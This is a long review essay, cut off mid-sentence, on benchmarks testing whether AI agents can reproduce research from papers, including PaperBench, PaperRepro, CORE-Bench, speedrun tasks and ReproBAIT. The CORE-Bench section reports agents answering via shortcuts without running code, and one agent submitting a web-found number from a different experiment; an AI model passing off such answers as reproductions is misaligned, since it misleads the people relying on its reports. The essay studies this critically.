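- **Ambiguity:** the text allows more than one reading of a definition or a procedure. In one paper, several agents update their strategies in a random order, but the paper doesn't say whether they draw a new order each round or keep the first one.
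- **Incompleteness:** the text omits part of the procedure, the model's structure, the preparation of the data, the evaluation, or the way to choose an important setting. One method had a setting that depended on quantities nobody knows in practice, and the authors later explained that users should simply try a range of values.
- **Inconsistency:** two sources, often the paper and its code, disagree about the objective, the model's design or a formal definition. One paper describes three network layers that feed straight into a classifier, whereas the code first joins the outputs of all three.

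The PaperBench audit's list of gap types has no category for inconsistencies between a paper and what its authors ran. A paper can describe a step in full detail and still get it wrong. Someone who has only the paper may never notice, much like the laser builders who tried to machine their electrodes to a precision the laser didn't need.

Language models are bad at finding such gaps unaided. Ma and colleagues tested 13 models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On the real cases, it accepted 31 per cent of the incomplete descriptions as ready and rejected 34 per cent of the ready ones. It identified the right gap in 16 per cent of the incomplete descriptions when it also had to classify the gap, and in 40 per cent of cases in a 50-case test when it didn't. Once the gap was identified, however, its question would resolve it about 80 per cent of the time.

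The model in the PaperBench audit had an easier job because it had a rubric listing what to look for. An audit saves a lot of computing because no one has to run a reproduction, but its main limitation is that it needs an expert's list of what a reproduction requires. OpenAI's engineers and the papers' authors spent weeks on each rubric. Most alignment papers have no rubric, and a model's unaided opinion of what they leave out would be a poor substitute.

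### Sufficient for which reader?

The audit found that the papers fully specify 37.3 per cent of the code requirements. Yet Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 per cent on PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only code requirements. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Code-Dev weights the requirements, covers three fewer papers, and gives the agent the addendum and access to the web. But even if the agent met every fully specified requirement, it would have had to meet nearly nine in ten of the others to reach 93 per cent of the total. Either the agent filled in most of what the audit counts as missing, or the judge accepted code that only looked right.

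In a small experiment in *IdeaAMBIG*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code for 20 methods whose descriptions each lacked one important detail. The code ran in 70 per cent of cases but implemented the intended detail in only 30 per cent. In many of the other cases, the model had chosen a plausible default. When it received the missing detail, 95 per cent of the programs ran and 90 per cent were faithful. This suggests that a running program is weak evidence that the description was complete, and that a judge that doesn't know the intended choice could easily accept the wrong one.

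Liu and colleagues call a research record sufficient if a "sufficiently capable" agent can reproduce the core claim from it, with no human help and no outside context. They describe this criterion as relative to capability, and say it measures whether the record contains the necessary information, not whether any present-day agent can make full use of it.

These are two different criteria. A more capable agent extracts more from a document and also needs less from it, because it can work out a missing setting or try several and keep the best. A very capable agent might reinvent a method from a one-paragraph summary, just as Collins allowed that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser. The summary would then be sufficient, although it contains almost none of the details. The ban on outside context doesn't prevent this, since the agent can still use what it learned in training.

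The audit avoids this difficulty by checking whether the text "fully specifies" each requirement for a reader who guesses nothing. That standard doesn't change as agents improve, which makes it useful for comparing papers from different years. But it is much stricter than working scientists need, so it makes every field look less codified than it is for the people in it.

### What a fuller research package changed

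Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a package that an agent can search and run. It contains the scientific argument, with each claim linked to the experiment that supports it, and the code, with its settings explained. It also contains the raw results and a record of what the researchers tried, including dead ends. For existing papers, an agent compiles the package from the available sources.

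They tested whether this helps by setting ten reproduction tasks for each of 15 PaperBench papers with public code. Two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task. One had the paper and the authors' code, while the other had only the package. The task instructions masked the expected results, but the paper and the package still contained them. A second model graded the attempts without knowing which agent had produced them.

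| Tasks | Paper and code, per cent | Package, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.2 | 85.1 |
| Medium | 62.9 | 68.5 |
| Hard | 46.0 | 54.5 |
| All, with harder tasks counting more | 57.4 | 64.4 |

This is a modest improvement, and we can learn little from it about papers on their own, because the agent without the package still had the authors' code. The comparison also unfairly favoured the package, because Liu and colleagues compiled it partly from PaperBench's rubrics, which were also the source of the grader's requirements. The published scores for individual papers don't quite match the overall figures either. They average 61.6 per cent with the package and 56.0 without it, a gain of 5.6 points instead of 7.0.

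The package improved the agents' answers to questions much more than it improved their reproductions. Accuracy on questions about settings and other configuration details in the PaperBench papers rose from 67.8 to 92.6 per cent. Missing information was evidently only one of the obstacles to reproducing the papers.

In one reinforcement-learning paper, for example, the agent with the package rewrote the program using a different software library. This cut the memory it needed from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes and allowed the agent to train 17 models. The other agent struggled with the authors' software and completed only three training attempts before its budget ran out. The agent with the package did much better, but the other agent's immediate problem was getting the software to work, not an omission in the paper.

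### Tacit knowledge as whatever more resources can restore

The audit treats everything beyond the text as a gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, instead ask what an agent would need in order to fill each gap. They start from Φ, the set of decisions that someone must get right to reproduce a paper's program, and define four levels of resources:

- R₀ is the paper itself.
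- R₁ adds the papers it cites, together with their code.
- R₂ adds execution feedback, which means the error messages, training logs and scores from running the reproduction.
- R₃ adds papers and code from the wider community that shares the same practices, plus the feedback from reproducing those papers.

They write R ⊢ φ if a given agent can correctly determine the decision φ from the resources R, and R ⊬ φ if it can't. The paper's tacit knowledge is then

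K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}.

A decision is tacit if the agent can't determine it from the paper but can with all the resources. Li and colleagues divide K by the level at which the decision first becomes determinable, and use Collins's names for the parts: relational (R₁), somatic (R₂) and collective (R₃).

If the medical-imaging paper omits the image size, but the code of an earlier paper it cites contains the value, the decision about image size is relational. If the agent discovers from the training log that its learning rate is too high, the correct rate is somatic. If researchers in the area always adjust the brightness of scans in a certain way, and an agent can learn this only by comparing many projects, the adjustment is collective. The names fit loosely, since debugging a program has little in common with balancing on a bicycle.

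The definition turns a vague idea into something that an experimenter can vary, but it excludes any decision that the agent can't determine even from R₃. Suppose researchers removed forty mislabelled scans before training and kept the only list of them. A reproduction may depend on that list, yet it doesn't count as tacit knowledge under this definition. For someone who wants to resume an abandoned line of research, losing such knowledge is the most serious loss, because more computing or reading can't recover it.

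K also depends on the agent. A better agent can determine more from the paper alone, which removes decisions from K, but it can also make better use of the other resources, which adds decisions that used to be out of reach. K for the same paper might therefore grow or shrink as agents improve.

### How PaperRepro fills the gaps

Li and colleagues built a system called PaperRepro around these resources. It works as follows.

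1. PaperRepro collects the cited papers that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank them by relevance to the implementation, and the system keeps the few with the best ranks.
2. It breaks the target method into components, such as a way of sampling data or a formula for scoring errors. It then works out which components it can copy from the cited papers' code, which it can adapt and which it has to write from scratch. From these it assembles a first program.
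3. It runs the program, compares the scores with the published ones and edits the code. It repeats this until the difference is small enough or it runs out of attempts.
4. It consults notes from earlier practice on 191 other papers. During that practice it grouped papers with similar code and recorded habits that recurred in at least half of a group and improved results on separate validation papers. It uses the notes from the most relevant groups to revise the program.

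The test set was 40 papers on recommender systems, time series and graph learning (machine learning on networks of connected items). They all appeared in 2025 or later, which reduces the risk that the model had memorised them. Some risk remains because every system in the comparison used Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025.

The main measure was the performance gap, which is the difference between the generated program's score and the official program's score, divided by the larger score. A program that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100 per cent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 per cent. The next best system, AutoReproduce, which also retrieves code from cited papers, averaged 34.72 per cent.

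A small gap doesn't prove that an agent has rebuilt the method. In the medical-imaging example, the new method scores 85 per cent and the old one 80. An agent that implemented only the old method would have a gap of 5/85, or 5.9 per cent, which is smaller than PaperRepro's average gap. PaperRepro also edits its code to bring the score closer to the published one, so it can reach the right number with the wrong settings. Somewhat reassuringly, human experts who rated the programs for faithfulness to the method, experimental settings and completeness gave PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10, against 6.23 for AutoReproduce.

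Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap on recommender systems, per cent | Gap on time series, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77 | 9.94 |
| Without the analysis of cited papers' code | 21.77 | 25.44 |
| Without patterns across many papers | 36.88 | 38.66 |
| Without the selection of relevant papers | 44.33 | 47.66 |
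| Without execution feedback | 49.55 | 52.33 |

Execution feedback made the biggest difference. No document supplies it, so the agent has to get it by trying things, as the laser builders did each time they switched on the current. PaperBench agents can also run their code, so they would have more than R₀ even without the addendum.

The ablation can't show how much of the missing knowledge is relational, somatic or collective. On recommender systems, the four removals increase the gap by a total of 109 points, which is more than the whole scale, so their effects must overlap. Measuring each share would require starting with the paper alone and adding one resource at a time, as the definition does.

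The table also casts doubt on the definition's assumption that extra resources never make an agent worse at determining a decision. Extra papers can distract real agents. PaperRepro did far worse without the step that discards less relevant papers. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that the system worked best with two cited papers on hard tasks and four on easier ones.

The notes on common practice are perhaps the most interesting result for codification. Li and colleagues produced one set with a large model and another with a smaller one, then gave them to four other models. Both sets improved the reproductions, by an average of between 9.4 and 13.2 per cent. If notes written by one model help another, they are codified knowledge in the ordinary sense. Collins thought nobody could foresee how to make a community's collective knowledge explicit. The practices in these notes may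 have been easier to capture because traces of them were already in public code, though nobody had compiled them into a guide.

### Do subfields keep their order?

The ranking of papers on PaperBench depended partly on the agent. The PaperRepro experiments allow the same check for subfields, because six systems attempted the same papers with the same underlying model. The table compares PaperRepro and AutoReproduce with ReAct, a simple general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

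| Performance gap, per cent | ReAct | AutoReproduce | PaperRepro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term forecasting | 82.11 | 31.87 | 3.27 |
| Sequential recommendation | 80.33 | 34.76 | 3.38 |
| General graph learning | 79.44 | 33.45 | 4.66 |
| Time-series classification | 78.57 | 38.23 | 5.03 |
| Graph learning with noisy labels | 77.11 | 28.56 | 5.79 |
| Short-term forecasting | 76.88 | 35.67 | 6.01 |
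| General recommendation | 77.85 | 28.34 | 8.77 |
| Graph structure learning | 81.22 | 39.78 | 17.86 |
| Multimodal recommendation | 81.66 | 36.42 | 20.17 |
| Anomaly detection | 80.66 | 40.12 | 25.44 |

ReAct's gaps range only from 76.88 to 82.11 per cent across the ten subfields. On the same papers, PaperRepro's range from 3.27 per cent for long-term forecasting to 25.44 per cent for anomaly detection. How much documentation appears to vary between subfields therefore depends on which agent is used. ReAct's gaps are so close to the maximum that they probably reflect how often its programs failed altogether, which leaves little room for the papers to make a difference.

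The ranking of subfields also changes from system to system. Long-term forecasting is ReAct's worst subfield and PaperRepro's best, and the rank correlation between the two systems is 0.03, essentially zero. ReAct's ranking may be mostly noise, since its reported variation between runs is 11 to 17 points for each subfield. But PaperRepro's rank correlation with AutoReproduce, a much stronger system, is still only 0.52.

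Systems of similar design agree much more closely. Paper2Code and DeepCode, two other systems built to turn papers into code, rank the ten subfields in the same order, and their correlation with AutoReproduce is 0.87. Agreement between two agents may therefore mean only that they have the same weaknesses. A convincing test of a subfield would need agents that work in quite different ways.

The difficulty ranking is partly consistent across systems, with anomaly detection, multimodal recommendation and graph structure learning among the five hardest subfields for all six. As with PaperBench's reinforcement-learning papers, this could be because the experiments are delicate rather than because the papers omit more. The samples are also tiny, with three to six test papers for each of the eight subfields whose papers Li and colleagues list.

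Long-term forecasting probably moved from last place to first because agents could reuse code from related papers. On time-series tasks, PaperRepro copied about half of its initial code from cited papers and adapted another 28 per cent. An agent that relies mainly on the paper has to write all of that code itself. A subfield's score can therefore depend as much on the code its researchers share as on how carefully they write their papers. An alignment agenda whose papers all build on one public codebase could be easy for a newcomer to resume even if each paper is sketchy, provided the newcomer knows where to find the code.

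## CORE-Bench: reproducing results when the code is supplied

PaperRepro had to borrow code from related papers, whereas an agent working on CORE-Bench gets the original code and data. The agent already has the whole method and only needs to make it run, but this can still be difficult. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 1,008 finance studies in which 484 failed to reproduce although their code and data were available. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers fully reproduced 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data, and in six cases they failed despite talking to the authors.

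### The task at three levels of difficulty

The benchmark has 270 tasks, three for each of 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Siegel and colleagues set aside half of the papers for developing agents and the other half for testing, so a test score on one level covers 45 tasks. All the code is in Python or R and comes from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code and data in packages that others can run.

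On the hardest level, an attempt runs as follows.

1. The agent receives the code, the data and a README, a file in which programmers explain how to use their software. It also receives questions about the results, such as a neural network's accuracy on test data after ten passes through the training data.
2. It works out which software libraries the code needs, and in which versions, and installs them.
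3. It finds the right script and runs it.
4. It searches the output, which may include figures, and writes its answers to a file.
5. The evaluators compare these answers with three runs of their own. Some programs give slightly different results each time, so they accept any answer in the range that their three runs would lead one to expect. The agent passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

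The easier levels give the agent more to start with.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers |
| Medium | Code, data, instructions and a Dockerfile | Run a given command, then find the answers |
| Hard | Code, data and a README | Install the software, work out the command, run it, then find the answers |

A Dockerfile contains instructions for building the exact software environment a program needs. With the invented medical-imaging paper, an agent on the Easy level would look for "85 per cent" in a folder of results. On the Hard level, it would first have to get the training script working to produce a result.

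Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds, the general-purpose AutoGPT and a version of it called CORE-Agent, which they had spent a few days adapting to the benchmark. These were the scores in 2024:

| Score, per cent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | 60.0 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, CORE-Agent | 44.4 | 32.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o, AutoGPT | 35.6 | 37.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, AutoGPT | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

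GPT-4o, now long out of date, scored 36 points lower on Hard than on Medium when run in CORE-Agent. The main difference was that Hard didn't supply the Dockerfile, though CORE-Agent's hints also varied by level, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A short file describing the software environment therefore made the difference between passing and failing on about a third of the papers. By 2026 the best agents passed nearly every Hard task without the file because they could work out the environment themselves.

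Agents in 2024 also did much better on Python than on R. R packages took longer to install, and R programs often wrote their results into long PDF documents. Computer science had the highest scores of the three disciplines, but a disproportionate share of its code was in Python. The differences between disciplines may therefore reflect programming language rather than how well each discipline documents its work.

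### How the benchmark came to be solved

In late November 2025, the CORE-Bench team tested Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, on the Hard level, where it scored 42 per cent with the CORE-Agent scaffold. A few days later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and that some of the grading was wrong. The team spent three days checking his results, then published a note titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

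| Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42 |
| Claude Code, original grading | 78 |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95 |

The new scaffold added 36 points and the corrected grading another 17. The model stayed the same, and so did the papers, except for one that the team dropped because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Someone who treated the score as a measure of the papers would have judged more than half of the code packages inadequate at first, and only 5 per cent a week later.

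The grading errors affected eight other tasks. For programs that give the same result every time, the three reference runs had produced a range of zero width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. Nobody had noticed these errors in 2024 because agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

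It would be convenient if one could subtract the effect of a scaffold, but it varies from model to model:

| Score on CORE-Bench Hard, per cent | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, while the others did better. The team didn't know why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones. The choice of scaffold also affected other companies' models. On the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22 per cent in one scaffold and 4 per cent in another.

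### Shortcuts and a corrected benchmark

Once agents could pass almost every task, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined how they were doing it. They used language models to flag suspicious steps in the logs of agents' runs, then checked those steps by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything.

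Agents could answer some questions without running the code, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the code runs. Some packages already contained the answer in an old output file or a finished document. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because a popular plotting library assigns colours in a standard order. Another asked for a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file.

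Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Closing the shortcuts didn't bring scores back down. The best agent scored 100 per cent, and the next four each failed one task, scoring 97.4 per cent.

They also built a set of 19 tasks, mostly from other disciplines, called CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution", meaning unlike the material developers had been working with). Ten tasks come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve configurations of OpenAI's Codex scored between 84 and 100 per cent on it. With so few tasks, one failure lowers a score by over five points, so the differences between these agents mean little. But the results suggest that agents hadn't merely adapted to the original benchmark's three disciplines.

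The corrected tasks gave Nadgir and colleagues a cleaner look at scaffolds. OpenCode, in the last column, is an open-source scaffold.

| Score on CORE-Bench v1.1, per cent | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 | 84.6 |

CORE-Agent produced both the best score and the worst. The models' reasoning settings differed somewhat between scaffolds, but that is unlikely to explain the 44-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores. GPT-5.1 also scored about 40 per cent higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it ended its runs much sooner.

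A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while failing different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For every task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each passed in at least one scaffold, so none of their failures shows that anything was missing from the authors' package. On one task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found an empty data folder because the links in it pointed to the wrong place. It searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. In the other two scaffolds, it ran the authors' code and got the right answer.

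### A randomised experiment with people

Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much an agent helps a person reproduce a result. They chose 20 papers, ten of them prize-winning machine-learning papers and ten from the social sciences, and picked one number from each to reproduce. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, made 50 attempts in total. The study randomly assigned who tried which paper and whether they used an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) or ordinary web searches without generative AI. Each attempt was limited to three hours.

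To estimate the effect, they fitted the model

log(duration) = α + β · condition + paper effect + researcher effect + error,

which allows for some papers being harder and some people being slower. Working without the agent raised the logarithm of the duration by 0.75, and since e to the power of 0.75 is about 2.1, these sessions lasted about 2.1 times as long. The standard error of 0.09, with only five researchers, leaves a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true effect may be larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts ran out of time and none of the others did. On the other hand, the five participants were co-authors of the study and knew which condition they were in.

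In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the person only had to start the machine and give the instructions. Agents hit about five obstacles per session and got past most of them without help. About 60 per cent of the obstacles arose while setting up the software, and only 7 per cent while extracting or reporting the result. Some of the missing knowledge was already in the package. One agent spent over half an hour on a problem it could have avoided by following the README, which gave the required version of R.

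The agents made people faster, but it isn't clear that they made them more accurate. People matched the published number in 18 of 25 attempts with an agent and 15 of 25 without one. Five of the manual attempts counted as failures because they ran out of time. Of the 20 that finished, 75% matched, slightly more than the 72% with an agent.

### What a successful run shows about codification

A paper's code is arguably the best place to look for codified knowledge. Siegel and colleagues open by quoting Buckheit and Donoho's 1995 remark that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship". On this view, the scholarship is the complete software and the instructions that generated the figures. A program can't run without its settings, so someone with the code can look up every setting that Liu and colleagues found missing from PaperBench's papers.

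A CORE-Bench pass shows that an agent with no contact with the authors could run this program and get the number it is supposed to produce. That gives a newcomer a working starting point. But the agent doesn't need to understand the method. It could reproduce the medical-imaging result without opening the file that defines the new training method.

Code also shows what the authors chose, but not why or which choices matter. If the program resizes every scan to 224 pixels, a reader can't tell whether the method depends on that size or whether the authors copied it from an earlier project. The laser builders had the same trouble with their electrodes. To apply the method to a different kind of scan, a newcomer has to know which settings can change.

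A pass also doesn't show that the paper is right. The evaluators compare the agent's answer with their own run of the same code, so a bug in the code would appear in both. AI as Normal Technology's announcement of the benchmark, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, describes this kind of reproduction as far more limited than replication, which requires running the experiments again and may involve new human subjects.

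People who reproduce a result by hand may learn how the code, data and paper fit together, a benefit that Nadgir and colleagues say their experiment didn't measure. If agents do the work in half the time but the researcher learns half as much, a field could become easier to reproduce while fewer people understand it. For someone hoping to revive an alignment agenda, the lost understanding would outweigh the time saved.

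The agents' repairs give some idea of how much easier it is to run a method than to rebuild it. Agents passed 95 per cent of the time when they found the cause of an error and fixed it directly, compared with 68 per cent when they gave up on the supplied program and wrote their own. Agents probably rewrite more often on harder tasks, but the gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where different runs had tried both approaches.

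Working code can also stop working over time. Four of the original 45 Hard tasks turned out to be unsolvable, some because data or software had disappeared. Another task, from an early version of the OOD set, gave one answer under Python 3.6, which the authors had used, and a different one under Python 3.12 with newer libraries. Someone may therefore need to maintain an abandoned project's code for it to be useful in five years.

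The success rate also can't show how much of a field's published code works, because Siegel and colleagues chose only code that worked. They started with 5,090 Code Ocean packages and kept those that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, gave stable and clearly labelled results, and worked on the team's own machines. Since a person had already reproduced every result, any failure on a sound task is the agent's. Measuring how much of a field's code works would require a random sample of its papers, including those whose code is broken or missing. In December 2025, the CORE-Bench team said they planned large-scale tests of agents on real-world papers, which could show how reproducibility varies between fields and over time.

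### AutoExperiment: hiding parts of the code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) describes AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which an agent uses the paper to rewrite parts deleted from a working program. It covers the range between CORE-Bench, which supplies all the code, and PaperBench, which supplies none.

1. The researchers chose four papers that other people had already replicated, with well-documented code that closely follows the text. They ran the code to confirm that it produced the published results.
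2. They identified 85 functions that carry out the core of the experiments. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as calculating an error score.
3. For each task they emptied one or more of these functions, leaving the rest of the program intact. Every combination of emptied functions is a separate task.
4. They removed all numerical results from the paper's text, so that the agent couldn't copy them.
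5. The agent receives the paper, the incomplete program and the command that runs the experiment. It writes the missing functions, runs the program and can correct its code before submitting a result.

In the medical-imaging example, the easiest task might remove only the function that adjusts the scans' brightness. A harder one would also remove the training loop and the function that calculates accuracy.

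The agents of 2025 did much worse as the number of missing functions rose from one to five. Some of this decline would happen however well the paper described each function, because a single mistake is enough to spoil the result. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of writing each function correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting two functions right and a 33 per cent chance of getting five right. So a steep decline doesn't mean that the paper leaves out more as one removes more code.

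The design could still reveal a lot about individual papers. Each function appears in many combinations, so one could find the functions that agents rarely manage to rebuild and check whether the paper describes them properly. This would take less work than writing a PaperBench rubric, since the original program already shows what the method needs. But one would have to allow for clues in the remaining code. An experienced programmer may be able to infer most of what a function does from its name, its inputs and how the rest of the program uses its output, so an agent could rebuild it correctly while learning little from the paper.

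The sample was also only four papers, and the selection favoured papers whose text matches their code unusually well. The 2025 results don't show how current agents perform, and nobody seems to have published a run with newer ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a test run only once shows how the models of that time performed but can't measure progress since.

### Hints for the NanoGPT speedrun

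*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) keeps the task fixed and changes the description instead of removing code. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The record time fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes by May 2025, and the code for every record is public.

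In each of 19 tasks, the agent receives the program for one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. It may get no hint at all, or one or more of these:

- **Pseudocode:** an outline of the change in a compact form that resembles a program.
- **Text:** a description of the change in ordinary English.
- **Mini-paper:** a short article about the change, written like a research paper.

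A language model, DeepSeek-R1, drafted the hints, and people checked and corrected them. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers,

FSR = (t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂),

where t₁ is the old record, t₂ the new record and t′ the agent's time. If the old record was ten minutes, the new one eight and the agent's program takes nine, the agent has recovered (10 − 9) / (10 − 8) = 0.5, or half of the improvement.

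Zhao and colleagues tested four models in five scaffolds. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent of the speedup on average. With hints, the averages across the five scaffolds were as follows:

| Speedup recovered, per cent (2025) | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41 | 20 | 16 | 33 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 34 |
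| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

For o3-mini, pseudocode was more than twice as useful as the mini-paper, although both described the same change. With only one hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the mini-paper, though its scores varied a lot between scaffolds. A field that published pseudocode for every method would therefore look well codified when tested with o3-mini but not with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

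Extra documentation sometimes lowered the agents' scores. Adding the English text to the pseudocode reduced o3-mini's average from 41 to 33 per cent, though it helped DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. One record depended on a software tool that may have been newer than the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues supplied an article explaining the tool, with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10 to 6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 9 to 7.

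They also tested whether an agent could build on its own work, as someone reviving a line of research would have to. Starting from the first record's program and with all three hints, o3-mini recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement. When it then had to add the second improvement to its own program, it recovered only about 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when it started from the human contestants' program. It recovered none of the third improvement. A line of research in which each paper builds on the last could therefore be much harder to resume than one would expect from the success rate on single papers.

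There seems to be no newer run of the hint experiment, but agents have clearly improved at the speedrun. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name set one of them, cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. In a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 training steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

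These agents were looking for their own improvements, whereas the 2025 agents had to reproduce known ones. NanoGPT-Bench measures how much of five months of human progress an agent can recover with limited computing. The best score that Doroshenko (2026) lists in *AI Benchmark Digest* is only 9.3 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, an agent that can set records unaided would probably do far better with hints than o3-mini did.

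Better agents would also make the hint experiment harder to interpret. The records are public, so a newer model may have learned the improvements in training and need no hint to reproduce them. When Prime Intellect ran newer models on the speedrun in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but every winning idea resembled something already in the literature. The agents had no internet access, so they had presumably either remembered these ideas or worked them out themselves.

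## ReproBAIT: the abstract alone against the full paper

In the speedrun experiment, a language model drafted the descriptions that agents received. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents either the abstract or the full text of a real paper, and compared the tools they built. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological risks.

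According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), some developers of AI tools for biology release only partial information, to protect a product's commercial value or to prevent misuse. AISI ran the experiment because this precaution may fail if an agent can rebuild the tool from what is public. The experiment also measures how much an agent gains from reading beyond the abstract.

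### Three tools and two documents

The researchers chose three published tools of increasing complexity. The simplest is a closed-source program for designing molecules. They withheld its name for commercial reasons and call it CMD. ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes a sequence for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein shapes. The agents had to reproduce only one function of each tool.

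Four agents took part: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T. Claude Fable 5 would have been a fifth, but it refused the task. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with each document, for 72 attempts in all. Every attempt had the same training data, one GPU and a limit of 12 hours. The agents could install general-purpose software packages but otherwise had no internet access. They could check their progress with the same measure the graders used, though not on the test data.

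The score is called reproduction fidelity:

fidelity = 100 × (score of the agent's tool) / (score of the released tool).

For ProteinMPNN, the underlying score is the share of positions at which the proposed sequence matches the natural one. The released tool matches 50.9 per cent of positions, which counts as a fidelity of 100. Random guessing would match about 5 per cent, a fidelity of roughly 10.

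Fidelity is a slightly misleading name, because the score doesn't depend on how the tool works. The agents were free to use any design, and an agent that scores 100 may have built something quite unlike the published method. PaperBench's rubrics are much stricter about design.

The instructions also differed in wording, not just in the attached document. For ProteinMPNN, the abstract-only instructions named the paper and described the job as replicating known results, while the full-paper instructions called for the best possible tool and offered the paper as context. This wording could explain some of the difference in scores.

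### What the rest of the paper added

ProteinMPNN gives the clearest comparison. These are the fidelities for all 24 attempts:

| Agent | Abstract: three attempts | Mean | Full paper: three attempts | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4, 101.1, 102.5 | 101.0 | 109.2, 112.5, 106.7 | 109.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5, 79.5, 82.2 | 82.1 | 93.3, 84.2, 94.1 | 90.5 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.4, 84.5, 89.3 | 87.1 | 80.9, 97.7, 97.4 | 92.0 | 4.9 |
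| Qwen3.8 | 78.6, 72.3, 52.9 | 67.9 | 68.9, 82.4, 78.7 | 76.7 | 8.8 |

The full paper raised every agent's mean by about 5 to 9 points, with an average gain of 7.7. On the underlying score, that is about four more correct positions in every hundred.

The choice of agent mattered far more than the choice of document. With the full paper, Opus 5 averaged 33 points more than Qwen3.8, over four times the average gain from having the full paper instead of the abstract. Opus 5's worst attempt from the abstract (99.4) beat the best attempt by any other agent with the full paper (97.7). Across the 24 attempts, differences between agents account for about 75 per cent of the variation in fidelity, and the choice of document for about 8 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent is almost all variation between attempts by the same agent with the same document. These percentages describe this experiment only,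 because the document would have accounted for a larger share if the four agents had been more evenly matched.

Three attempts are too few to pin down the gain for any one agent. Opus 5 is the only agent whose attempts with the paper all beat its attempts without it. One of Kimi K3's attempts with the paper came out below all three of its attempts from the abstract. The standard error of a gain is

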